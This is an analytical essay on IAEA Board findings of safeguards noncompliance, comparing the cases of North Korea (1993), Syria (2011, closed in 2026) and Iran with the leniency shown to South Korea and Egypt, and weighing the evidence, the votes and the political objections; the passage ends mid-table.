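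Iran's own behaviour, though, makes it hard to accept that verification is "impossible". The Arms Control Association reports that Iran suspended cooperation after the June 2025 strikes and has refused to provide updated reports on its nuclear material, which it could send without admitting inspectors to the bombed sites. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in late September 2026 that Iran would accept verification under a diplomatic agreement. Iran can fairly say that an agreement would make the sites safer, but Pezeshkian was also treating access as something to bargain with.

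The Board made its 2025 noncompliance finding the day before Israel's first strike, so the strikes cannot have caused it. This weakens the broadest version of Iran's argument. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that what the resolution called noncompliance stemmed from the attacks.

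China, Iran and Russia say that the finding "paved the way" for the attacks. The attacks began one day after the finding, which is too little time to plan such a campaign, so the finding more likely gave Israel a useful justification than caused the strikes. Its usefulness to Israel does not show that it was false.

### The claim that the report had no legal basis

In the same statement of 9 September 2026, the three governments told the Board that reporting Iran to the Security Council "lacks a legal basis". They said that the 2025 finding was "politically motivated and far-fetched", and that a report would aggravate the situation and contradict the sponsors' stated commitment to diplomacy. The last two objections are reasons to think a report unwise, but they would not make it unlawful.

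The lawyers' disagreement over Article XII.C and paragraph 19 does not help the findings' critics either, because the Board had the authority to report Iran under both readings. A serious legal challenge would have to show that the 2025 finding itself was invalid, and calling it far-fetched does not show that.

Iran, Russia and China make a separate legal objection to the E3's use of the JCPOA's "snapback" procedure in September 2025 to restore the UN sanctions resolutions that the deal had suspended. They say that the attempt was void and that all the provisions of Resolution 2231, through which the Security Council had endorsed the deal, expired on 18 October 2025. They argue that the Director General therefore has no basis for reporting on those resolutions, and that asking him to do so "risks politicizing" a technical matter. The Arms Control Association's account links that phrase to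 the report on noncompliance, but the three governments were talking about snapback.

Iran argues that the E3 could not invoke snapback because they had broken their own commitments under the JCPOA, according to a United Nations transcript. The sponsors call the restored resolutions "a clear, legal and operational reality". The dispute affects whether Iran must stop enriching uranium, but not Iran's safeguards agreement, which rests on the NPT and would apply even if the JCPOA had never existed.

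China's political objection is more persuasive than the legal ones. Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Li Song, told the Board that sending the issue to the Security Council offered no way forward. He urged a return to talks, citing a memorandum that the United States and Iran had signed in June. Since Russia and China can veto new sanctions, the report to the Council was unlikely to force Iran to do anything or to gain the United States much, which makes it a less useful instrument of American policy than Iran suggests.

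### Where the two cases part

Much of the legal argument could go either way without changing anyone's view of the Board. The defenders and critics of the findings differ more deeply on six questions, all of which evidence can help to answer:

- Did the facts hold up when inspectors later obtained better evidence?
- Did the Board treat like cases alike, especially Iran, South Korea and Egypt?
- How far did bargaining decide when the Board made a finding or reported it?
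- Do governments change their votes when the evidence changes, or only when their alliances do?
- Is the Director General independent of the governments that supply the IAEA with money and intelligence?
- Do findings bring a state back into compliance, or do they give it a reason to shut inspectors out?

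## North Korea 1993: a finding reached on samples and satellite images

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea took more than six years, and many governments assumed it had something to hide. The agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992. Within a year the Board found North Korea in noncompliance. Findlay considers this the first case to follow the Statute's procedure roughly as written.

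The IAEA based its case on laboratory analysis of samples its own inspectors had taken and on satellite images from the United States. North Korea objected most strongly to the images, so it matters how much the case depended on them.

### Plutonium and waste that did not match

On 4 May 1992 North Korea submitted its initial report, the list of nuclear material and facilities that inspectors then check. Hans Blix, then IAEA Director General, told the Security Council in April 1993 that the report listed a reprocessing plant at the Yongbyon nuclear centre and the plutonium separated there, according to the text of his briefing (IAEA 1993). Findlay writes that the report left out both, which appears to be a mistake. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium from the waste. North Korea called this one the Radiochemical Laboratory and said it had used the plant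 only once, in 1990, to extract a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods from its 5-megawatt experimental reactor. The dispute was therefore about how often North Korea had separated plutonium, and how much.

Inspections began in late May, and by July the results no longer matched North Korea's account. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), which the Board sent to the Security Council, describes the mismatch in general terms. The plutonium did not match what North Korea had said about the fuel's time in the reactor, nor did it match the waste. Blix compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" and said there should be undeclared plutonium corresponding to the waste and undisclosed waste corresponding to the plutonium. The analysis also suggested several rounds of reprocessing rather than one.

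Such inferences start from the mix of plutonium isotopes. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium-239, and the longer the fuel stays in, the more of that becomes plutonium-240. The ratio of the two shows how heavily the reactor irradiated the fuel. Reprocessing does not change this ratio and leaves traces of plutonium in the waste, so plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should have the same ratio. If the ratios differ, the plutonium and waste probably came from different batches.

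Radioactive decay can then date the separation. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which sets the clock to zero. If we ignore the much slower decay of americium itself, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 after *t* years is

*e*^(λ*t*) − 1, where λ = ln 2 / 14.3, or about 0.048 per year.

The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Plutonium from a single campaign in 1990 should all give roughly the same date, so samples with clearly different dates point to more than one campaign.

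Dating plutonium by its americium content can give misleading results. A mixture of old and new plutonium gives an average age, and plutonium looks older than it is if the operators left some americium in it. A poorly executed first run could therefore produce some spread in the dates. Operating records and more samples can resolve these doubts, and the inspectors asked for both. According to the IAEA, North Korea never gave a satisfactory explanation or adequate documents.

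Isotope ratios also cannot show how much plutonium is missing. Blix said it could be grams or kilograms, and the IAEA counts eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The waste could have shown how much there was. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram produced leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, enough plutonium for a bomb would leave some 1,600 cubic metres, which is hard to hide.

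### Two suspected waste sites

In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit two sites at Yongbyon that the IAEA suspected of holding nuclear waste. One turned out to be unrelated to nuclear work, and the IAEA dropped it. The other was a building under military control near the Radiochemical Laboratory. The North Koreans said it had one storey, and the officials saw only military equipment inside.

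Satellite pictures taken during the building's construction later showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Blix said its design strongly suggested a nuclear waste store. Other pictures, from that autumn, showed a second site being covered with earth. Somebody had removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. The second site's layout closely resembled a waste site the IAEA knew at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad.

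Blix first tried to get inspectors to the two sites without a special inspection, which the IAEA had never used against an undeclared site. North Korea's atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, had earlier invited IAEA officials to see sites, declared or not, and Blix asked for a visit under that invitation at a meeting that began on 30 November. The North Koreans did not refuse, but said taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal". A senior IAEA mission to Pyongyang in January 1993 and nearly two weeks of talks between inspectors and North Korean experts did not change North Korea's position. On 9 February, Blix formally requested a special inspection.

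Blix took the matter to the Board on 22 February. In a closed session, his staff presented the sample results and the satellite pictures. According to Findlay, this was the first time anyone had shown American intelligence to the Board. In public, Blix described the source only as "a third party". North Korea's ambassador also saw the pictures and called them fake.

Using the pictures was risky for an agency that depends on being seen as neutral. North Korea and the United States had never signed a peace treaty after the Korean War, and most governments on the Board had no satellites of their own to check what they were shown. Britain, France and the United States wanted the Board to insist on the inspection, while Brazil, China, India and Russia resisted. Mohamed ElBaradei, then one of Blix's senior staff, later called the session "a quiet milestone", because references to intelligence became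 much more routine afterwards, including in the Syrian case.

However, the pictures only suggested where to look. The evidence that something was missing came from samples the IAEA took at North Korean facilities. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, notes that Americans would almost certainly not have been able to visit those facilities. A forged picture could have sent inspectors to an empty cellar, but it could not have altered plutonium that North Korea had itself presented for sampling. If the pictures were fake, a visit would also have been the easiest way to prove it.

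### From a request to a finding

On 25 February the Board adopted resolution GOV/2636 without a vote. It decided that access to the two sites and to further information was "essential and urgent", which obliged North Korea to grant it. Blix was to report back within a month.

North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not yet consider receiving inspectors. The United States and South Korea had resumed their joint military exercise, Team Spirit, and North Korea had declared a "state of semi-war". Two days later it announced that it was leaving the NPT. Blix answered that withdrawal took three months and that the safeguards agreement applied until then. On 16 March Choi wrote that his country "cannot receive the Agency inspection teams". The Board met again on 18 March and confirmed, once more without a vote, that the agreement remained in force. Blix then warned Choi that without access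 he would have to report noncompliance. Choi's last telex, on 30 March, offered consultations but ruled out any discussion of a special inspection.

In GOV/2645, adopted on 1 April, the Board found North Korea in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The Board reported both findings to the Security Council "as required by" Article XII.C of the Statute and "in accordance with" the agreement's version of paragraph 19.

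The Board found North Korea in noncompliance because it had refused access. Blix had reported that the country was keeping inspectors out of the two sites, withholding the additional information and refusing even the ordinary inspections that check an initial report. The Board did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium or was building a bomb.

Findlay gives the vote as 28 to two, with China and Libya against and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstaining. The Independent's report at the time gives the same positions for China, Libya and Pakistan. Findlay's numbers add up to 34, so one of the 35 members seems not to have voted. Four-fifths of the whole Board supported the finding, compared with just under half in the Syrian case.

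The Board had adopted its two earlier resolutions without a vote. By April the evidence of noncompliance was stronger, because North Korea had put its refusal in writing. But in the April resolution the Board also referred the case to the Security Council, and the six governments that withheld their support probably objected more to the referral than to the evidence.

### North Korea's objections

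In its withdrawal statement of 12 March, North Korea said that the two sites were military installations with no nuclear role, and so outside the IAEA's competence. Blix replied that he had no interest in anything military and only wanted to know what the space under the floor was for. He offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided that inspectors could take samples. He was surely right that calling a site military could not settle the matter, since any state could then protect a hidden store by putting army equipment in it. North Korea's safeguards agreement does let the country use nuclear material for non-explosive military purposes, but only after informing the IAEA and making an arrangement with it.

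The complaint about espionage has more substance. North Korea accused the IAEA of acting on intelligence fabricated by "a belligerent party", and predicted that the United States would demand "one military site today and another tomorrow". An inspection based on an enemy's intelligence lets the enemy test its guesses. The safeguards agreement forbids the IAEA to pass what it learns to any government, but allows it to give the Board specific information that the Board needs, and the United States always has a seat on the Board. In this case the danger was limited, because the IAEA had asked for access to two places, both inside a nuclear research centre. It had also shown in September that it would drop a suspicion that a visit disproved.

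North Korea also accused the IAEA of double standards for ignoring its demand for inspections of American nuclear weapons in South Korea. The United States had announced that it was withdrawing its tactical nuclear weapons, and North Korea called this trickery. But the agreement inspectors were enforcing covered only North Korea's nuclear material and gave them no right to look for another country's weapons.

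Choi's main procedural complaint was that Blix had taken the discrepancies to other governments when ordinary inspections and talks could have resolved them. By then, however, the IAEA and North Korea had been discussing them for more than seven months. North Korea also changed its account, as Choi had written that the country could not receive inspectors at all, but less than three weeks later, on 5 April, its foreign ministry said it had "never rejected" ordinary inspections.

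The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that the North Koreans would not discuss the discrepancies at talks in Pyongyang that September. They demanded that the IAEA apologise, rescind its resolutions on noncompliance and the special inspection, and call the responsible staff to account.

### A weak response and a bargain

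On 8 April the Security Council answered the Board's report with a mild statement of concern. On 11 May it adopted Resolution 825, which "called upon" North Korea to comply and imposed no penalty. Findlay attributes the wording to Chinese opposition. A month later, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT one day before it would have taken effect.

North Korea then claimed a "unique status", half in and half out of the treaty. In a letter circulated to the UN Security Council (1994), it argued that the United States and the IAEA had accepted this status in practice. On this basis it allowed only the work needed to preserve "continuity of safeguards". When inspectors came in August 1993, North Korea at first would let them only change the tapes and batteries in their surveillance equipment. By December Blix was reporting that safeguards no longer gave any meaningful assurance even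 about the declared facilities.

The most serious loss of evidence came in spring 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its 5-megawatt reactor. It said this was the first fuel the reactor had used. If it was a replacement, the original fuel might have supplied undeclared plutonium. Inspectors could have tested the claim by measuring selected rods to see how heavily the reactor had irradiated them. The IAEA had been asking since February 1993 for those rods to be set aside, but North Korea began unloading without doing so, and by early June the damage was irreversible. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) says that North Korea had rejected three other ways to save the evidence, none of which posed a technical or safety problem.

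On 10 June 1994 the Board found that North Korea was widening its noncompliance and suspended the IAEA's non-medical assistance to the country. North Korea left the IAEA three days later, though it remained bound by its safeguards agreement.

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea concluded the Agreed Framework, which made the scope of IAEA inspections depend on their political talks, although the IAEA had insisted that it could not allow this. North Korea froze its main facilities at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. It would not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, just before the delivery of key nuclear components. On 11 November the Board authorised the IAEA to carry out its new tasks (IAEA 1996).

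The finding remained in force, but the Board had told North Korea to remedy its noncompliance "forthwith", and the deal delayed that for years. ElBaradei complained that it put North Korea in "an automatic state of noncompliance". The deal also complicates North Korea's claim that the United States wanted the finding as a pretext for sanctions, since Washington settled for a freeze and offered reactors. But it shows that American policy had more influence than the Statute on what happened after the finding.

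The bargain collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. That December North Korea disabled the seals and cameras on its frozen facilities, as the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reported to the Board, and told the inspectors to leave. It withdrew from the NPT in January 2003. The following month the Board found it "further in non-compliance" by 31 votes to none, with Cuba and Russia abstaining, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003). China, which had voted against the 1993 finding, did not oppose this one. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until after North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, more than thirteen years after the Board's first report.

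### How far later events confirm the evidence

The 2006 test makes North Korea's claim to a purely peaceful programme very hard to believe. But it does not prove that the inspectors were right in 1993, because it does not show that the country had undeclared plutonium in 1992. The plutonium in the 2006 device could have come entirely from the fuel unloaded in 1994, which inspectors had known about and watched for eight years. That fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and North Korea said in 2003 that it had reprocessed the fuel.

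UNIDIR notes that the 1993 investigation also found that North Korea had breached an older, narrower safeguards agreement in the 1970s and 1980s, so the discrepancies were not an isolated lapse by a state new to the rules. The IAEA also reported results that favoured North Korea, which an agency determined to find a violation would have had little reason to do. After finding broken seals at the Radiochemical Laboratory in March 1994, inspectors took samples and radiation measurements there and reported no sign that North Korea had recently reprocessed fuel.

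No inspector ever took a sample at either waste site, so the satellite evidence remains untested. Heinonen's study for UNIDIR found that the IAEA had carried out no inspections in North Korea since April 2009. The amount of undeclared plutonium, if any, is still unknown, and unloading the reactor destroyed the best means of calculating it.

North Korea probably separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The sample results suggested this before the Board saw any American satellite image, and North Korea's explanations did not account for them. But the Board did not need to prove it, because Choi's letters were sufficient evidence that North Korea had refused the access its agreement required.

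## Syria 2011: a disputed finding checked on the ground in 2026

North Korea never let inspectors examine its two suspected waste sites, so nobody knows whether the satellite images of them were interpreted correctly. The Syrian case is a better test. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in noncompliance over a building that Israel had already destroyed, and half the members did not support the finding. Fifteen years later, under a new government, Syria let inspectors watch while excavators uncovered what was left of the building.

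### From the air strike to a single inspection

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the desert of eastern Syria, near the Euphrates, at a site that the IAEA calls Dair Alzour and others call Al Kibar. Israel stayed officially silent. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research group, the explanation for the strike came mostly through leaks from American and Israeli officials, who said North Korea had helped Syria build a copy of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon.

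President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that the target was an unfinished military building and that Syria was "not interested in any nuclear activity", according to al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026). The IAEA (2010) later reported that Syria had cleared and levelled the site by the end of October.

The United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008, seven months after the strike, so inspectors could not ask to visit the building while it was standing. A visit then would probably have settled the question. Even the Board's 2011 resolution noted the Director General's regret that the information came late and that force was used before inspectors could examine the site.

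Syria let inspectors into the site once, on 23 June 2008. The IAEA (2009) reported that their samples contained a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles, of a type not in Syria's declared inventory. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. This was a poor explanation because uranium munitions normally contain depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than the natural uranium in the samples.

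Syria did not let the inspectors return. By March 2010 they were still asking for construction documents and for access to the places where Syria had taken the rubble, munition remains and any salvaged equipment, according to the IAEA (2010). They also wanted access to three other locations they suspected were connected to the site. The Arms Control Association reported that satellite images showed Syria had landscaped all three and removed large containers shortly after the IAEA asked to visit. A senior UN official said at the time that the IAEA had no information linking these locations to making fuel or separating plutonium.

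### What Amano concluded and what the Board found

Yukiya Amano, who became Director General in December 2009, gave Syria more than a year to explain itself. On 24 May 2011 he reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

The technical case depended on comparing the building with Yongbyon. Two states, presumably the United States and Israel, had supplied photographs, and the IAEA had obtained images of its own. According to NTI's *Syria Nuclear Overview*, the IAEA estimated that the reactor had 843 fuel channels and could produce at least 25 megawatts of heat, and that its dimensions were similar to those of the Yongbyon reactor. (This is the reactor described earlier as having 5 megawatts, which is its electrical output.)

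Such a reactor burns natural uranium, so its owner needs no enrichment plant. It makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat. Running at 25 megawatts for 300 days a year, it would produce about 6.8 kilograms annually, a little less than the IAEA's eight-kilogram benchmark for a bomb.

By Hibbs's account, Amano looked for other data to check the American conclusion against, including unclassified French satellite radar. Hibbs (2011) adds in *The IAEA and Syria* that the IAEA's safeguards experts were "virtually certain", and that its lawyers had inserted "very likely" out of caution.

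On 9 June the Board made a narrow finding. Its resolution, published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), found that Syria had breached Articles 41 and 42 of its safeguards agreement by building a reactor without declaring it and by not supplying the design information. Syria could be in breach even though the reactor was unfinished because it had accepted modified Code 3.1, which applies from the decision to build.

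The Board did not find that Syria had hidden nuclear fuel or was trying to make a weapon. The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, went further, telling the Board that Syria had built the reactor "for the express purpose of producing plutonium" for possible use in weapons. The resolution's preamble mentioned "concerns regarding the maintenance of international peace and security", which echoes the UN Charter's language on the Security Council's powers.

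### Why half the Board held back

The sponsors won with 17 votes, 13 of them their own. They were mostly European governments, along with the United States, Australia, Canada and South Korea. Japan, Singapore, Cameroon and the United Arab Emirates also voted in favor.

The IAEA does not publish the tally, but accounts from the time agree that Russia and China both voted no. Hibbs, who was in Vienna for the meeting, lists them among the six opponents, with Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela. Peter Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* and Naharnet's same-day report, *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims*, also list both as voting against. Naharnet quotes Russia telling the Board before the vote, "we will vote against it". China told the same meeting that it saw no reason to adopt the resolution.

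Both governments argued that a destroyed reactor threatened nobody. A diplomat from a country that abstained likewise told Crail that "if there ever was a threat, it was destroyed by the Israelis." The sponsors had invited this objection by citing peace and security in the preamble, and Hibbs reports that even some of their supporters found that claim problematic. But this is an argument against reporting Syria to the Security Council, not against the finding of noncompliance. It also left out the fuel that a nearly completed reactor should have had ready, which nobody outside Syria could locate in 2011.

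Some governments distrusted the evidence because it began with intelligence from the United States, Israel's main ally, and probably from Israel itself. They had good reason to be careful after the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Intelligence also mattered more in Syria than in North Korea, where inspectors had sampled the disputed plutonium themselves. The inspectors' samples from the Syrian site contained particles of undeclared uranium, but the IAEA also needed the photographs to show that the building had been a reactor.

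Other abstaining governments accepted the technical work but thought "very likely" too weak a basis for a report to the Security Council. One of their diplomats called the legal basis "fragile". However, Article XII.C sets no standard of proof, and "very likely" comfortably meets the balance of probabilities that Carlson proposed. A stricter standard would also have rewarded Syria for levelling the site. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation official, thought it an important precedent that the IAEA could reach a reasonable conclusion without the accused state's help.

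The critics had a stronger case about the special inspection, which Amano never requested although the United States had urged him to. Heinonen, who had led the Syrian investigation until August 2010, told Crail that it would have been "a logical step" and that the case would have been clearer if the Secretariat had used all its powers. Bruno Pellaud, another former head of the safeguards department, said that a Syrian refusal "would have lent much more substance to the referral". In 1993 the Board could point to North Korea's written refusals and did not have to prove what was under the floor. By 2011 inspectors would have found a levelled site at Dair Alzour, but a special inspection would also have required Syria to open the three other locations or refuse in front of the whole Board.

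Politics outside the boardroom made the vote even harder. NATO was bombing Libya, and the day before the vote, European governments circulated a draft Security Council resolution condemning Assad's violent suppression of protests. An ambassador from a Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) country told Hibbs that the nuclear resolution was "meant to further the goal of regime change". A senior Western official denied any link and said the IAEA had to deal with Syria's nuclear programme whatever else was happening there.

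Syria did little to help its defenders. Two days after Amano's report, it promised to "fully cooperate" but didn't offer any particular document or visit. The same Western official said that at a technical briefing on 2 June, Syria disputed the IAEA's conclusion and produced no evidence for its own. Hibbs describes a speech of about 50 minutes in which Syria told the Board, in effect, that it had never needed to cooperate. He writes that NAM speakers focused on Israel's air raid and missed the better objections, though South Africa and a few others raised them.

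### Thirteen years of little progress

The Security Council took no action on the report. Hibbs had predicted this within days of the vote, because Russia and China could each veto a resolution.

In February 2012 Syria told the IAEA that it would reply in detail later, citing the security situation as the country slid into civil war. It had not done so by summer 2023, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024). The IAEA's list of its reports to the Board on Syria has no entries between September 2014 and September 2023.

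The first progress came while Assad was still in power. Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019, met him in Damascus in March 2024, and that June Syria let inspectors visit two of the three related locations and take samples. The IAEA's report makes clear that this sampling took place away from the bombed site, although some later press accounts said it took place there. Inspectors later sampled the third location. In September 2025 Grossi reported that the samples had revealed uranium, which the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) described as "originating from human activity".

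By then rebels had overthrown Assad, in December 2024, and the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, had promised the IAEA unrestricted access.

### What inspectors found in 2026

On 17 July 2026, Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site it had never disclosed to inspectors and invited them to check it for nuclear material. Grossi went there with a team in August. He said they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach what Assad's officials had hidden (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, Associated Press).

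The team found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Some 55 tonnes were in finished fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). The core of the Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so the rods are roughly one full load for a reactor of that design. The IAEA also established that a plant in Syria had made the rods.

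Excavation had exposed part of the buried works at Dair Alzour by the time inspectors returned on 29 August. The IAEA reported that the cooling infrastructure there was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". It also described what the three related locations were for, which it had been unable to do in 2011. According to AP's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), one was for uranium conversion or fuel fabrication, another for storing construction material, and the third for storage and "planned reprocessing activities". If that is right, Syria intended to separate plutonium from the spent fuel, although the IAEA had no information suggesting this in 2008.

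Two Reuters reports differed on how certain the IAEA now was. On 1 September, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the IAEA had confirmed the site was a reactor under construction. Eight days later, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the IAEA had confirmed it was "very likely" a reactor.

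The IAEA's report is confidential, but the passages that journalists and governments have quoted or paraphrased largely explain the difference. The IAEA confirmed its 2011 assessment, which contained the words "very likely". It also wrote, without that qualification, that it was "able to establish" that Syria had failed to report nuclear material, facilities and activities, including the reactor under construction. The EU (2026) likewise described "a gas-cooled graphite-moderated nuclear reactor under construction" when it summarised the report to the Board. "Confirmed" is the better description, because an agency cannot establish that a state failed to declare a reactor while doubting that the reactor existed.

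On 9 September the Board adopted a resolution by consensus that "terminated" the 2011 finding. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had proposed it. In 2011 Jordan had abstained, and Egypt's ambassador had criticised the IAEA's handling of the case at length. The text commended Syria for "resolving its non-compliance", which presumes that Syria had been non-compliant, and neither Russia nor China objected. Their silence does not show that they had changed their minds, because objecting would only have kept a cooperative Syria in non-compliance.

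### What the discoveries settle

The Board was right that Syria had secretly built a reactor, but its finding understated the breach because Syria had also hidden the fuel and the plant that made it. The claim that the case had ended with the bombing looks much weaker now, because tonnes of natural uranium metal lay outside safeguards for the fifteen years after the Board's vote. The metal cannot be used directly in a weapon, but a state could irradiate it in another reactor to make plutonium.

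Iran still objects to how the IAEA reached its conclusion. On the day of the closure, Iran (2026) told the Board that assessments should not rest "solely" on information from third parties, satellite imagery and speculation, and that Israeli attacks and threats had been among the main obstacles to resolving the case. The principle is sound, and one correct conclusion does not make intelligence reliable in general. But the Syrian assessment did not rest solely on such material, because inspectors had themselves found the uranium particles. It was also Syria, not Israel, that levelled the ruins and kept inspectors away for years afterwards. Zappei and Colborne (2026) reported in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* that Grossi thinks it "very possible" that Syria also set off explosions at the site to frustrate an investigation.

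The reactor's purpose is less certain than its existence. Grossi called the design very efficient at producing material for weapons, but said that "intentions cannot be judged". According to *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026), Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, sees "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria and suggests that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea, possibly for resale. Davies's confident statement about Syria's intentions therefore remains unproven, and the Board was wise to leave it out of the finding.

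North Korea's part in the project is also unresolved. Grossi said he had no instruction to investigate it further. The UK Government told the Board there was still "a wider story to be told" and asked for more information on where the material had come from.

### Selectivity and timing

Proof that Syria broke its agreement does not refute the complaint that the Board pursues some states and spares others. The case gives that complaint some support, because governments with intelligence on the reactor decided when to tell the IAEA, and did so only after Israel had destroyed it. Something similar may have happened with the uranium store. ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026) reports that Israel bombed the entrances to a secret nuclear storage site shortly after Assad fell, and that this may be the site Syria declared in July 2026. If so, Israel knew of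 the store more than a year and a half before Syria told the IAEA.

Diplomacy also affected when the case closed. The August inspections came after the United States had negotiated understandings with Syria and Israel, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). The analyst Charles Lister told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that Syria's new leaders wanted to clear the nuclear and chemical weapons cases they had inherited because these could hold back the country's return to normal international relations.

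The Board closed the noncompliance case eight days after it received the report, with the excavation unfinished and no Additional Protocol in force in Syria. The Nordic and Baltic states (2026) supported the closure and said the report confirmed the accuracy of the Board's earlier findings, but noted that some sample results were still pending. A less welcome government might have had to wait for those results. But Syria had by then supplied the accounting reports and design information whose absence had put it in breach, and the uranium was under IAEA surveillance, so the Board had a legal reason to close the case as well as a political one.

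## Why South Korea and Egypt were not found in noncompliance

The Syrian discoveries show that the Board can be right about an adversary of the United States, but they don't show whether it would have been as strict with a friend. The best available test of that is how the Board treated South Korea and Egypt. In 2004 and 2005, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported that both countries had failed to declare nuclear material and experiments, and the Board found neither in noncompliance. Iran had hidden much the same kinds of work, and the Board found it in noncompliance in September 2005.

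### South Korea's experiments

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a government laboratory, had enriched uranium in 2000. They had vaporised uranium metal and shone lasers through the vapour, using light that uranium-235 atoms absorb and uranium-238 atoms do not. Atoms that absorb enough of this light lose an electron, and an electric field can then pull them onto a collector. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and obtained 200 milligrams of enriched material, which averaged about 10 per cent uranium-235 and peaked at 77 per cent.

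Most power reactors use uranium enriched to below 5 per cent, while bomb designers want about 90. A laser can reach 77 per cent in one pass over a tiny sample, so that figure does not prove an interest in weapons, although the journalist Gareth Porter argues in Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* that it could mean nothing else. Reaching 77 per cent with centrifuges would have to be deliberate, because each one raises enrichment only slightly. The whole product contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Still, the scientists had shown that the method worked, which would be useful to a weapons programme.

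South Korea volunteered this information, but only after denying it. When inspectors finally got into the laser centre in March 2004, after two refusals, South Korea would not let them take samples and still maintained that its laser programme used no nuclear material. Most of the rest came out because inspectors asked:

- In 1982 scientists in Seoul dissolved uranium that they had irradiated in a research reactor, in order to study how to separate the plutonium. It had contained about 0.7 grams. The next year South Korea wrote the fuel off in its accounts as unirradiated. Inspectors found suspicious particles in samples taken in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not admit the experiment until March 2004.
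- In the 1980s South Korea made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal. Its August 2004 declaration left out part of this work, and inspectors uncovered it.
- Between 1979 and 1981 scientists tried to enrich uranium chemically, with almost no success. South Korea disclosed this in October 2004, after the IAEA asked about published information.

### Egypt's undeclared material

Egypt's case began when inspectors noticed that current and former officials of its atomic energy authority had published papers on work that Egypt had not declared. ElBaradei's only report to the Board on the matter, in February 2005, listed 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, about 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and some imported fuel rods enriched to 10 per cent. Uranium tetrafluoride can be converted in one chemical step into the gas that enrichment plants use.

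According to the Arms Control Association, Egypt had also irradiated small amounts of natural uranium in 16 experiments between 1990 and 2003. It then dissolved the uranium, a key step towards separating plutonium, but did not separate any. In the late 1970s it had hired a foreign company to build a pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. Egypt tested the plant in 1987 without declaring it, and never completed it.

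Egypt said that it and the IAEA had "differing interpretations" of its obligations. ElBaradei, an Egyptian, blamed poor oversight and "sloppiness and neglect". Findlay repeats ElBaradei's story that the Egyptians had tried to delay the first inspection because they were embarrassed by the state of the rooms and wanted to clean them.

Some evidence supports this account. In 2004 Egypt's atomic energy authority told the IAEA that it lacked the power to control all the nuclear material in the country. Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, accepts this as an explanation but not an excuse, and points out that ElBaradei's report to the Board did not mention it.

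### The quantities beside Iran's

The figures for Iran below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, which ElBaradei sent to the Board in November 2003.

| | South Korea | Egypt | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
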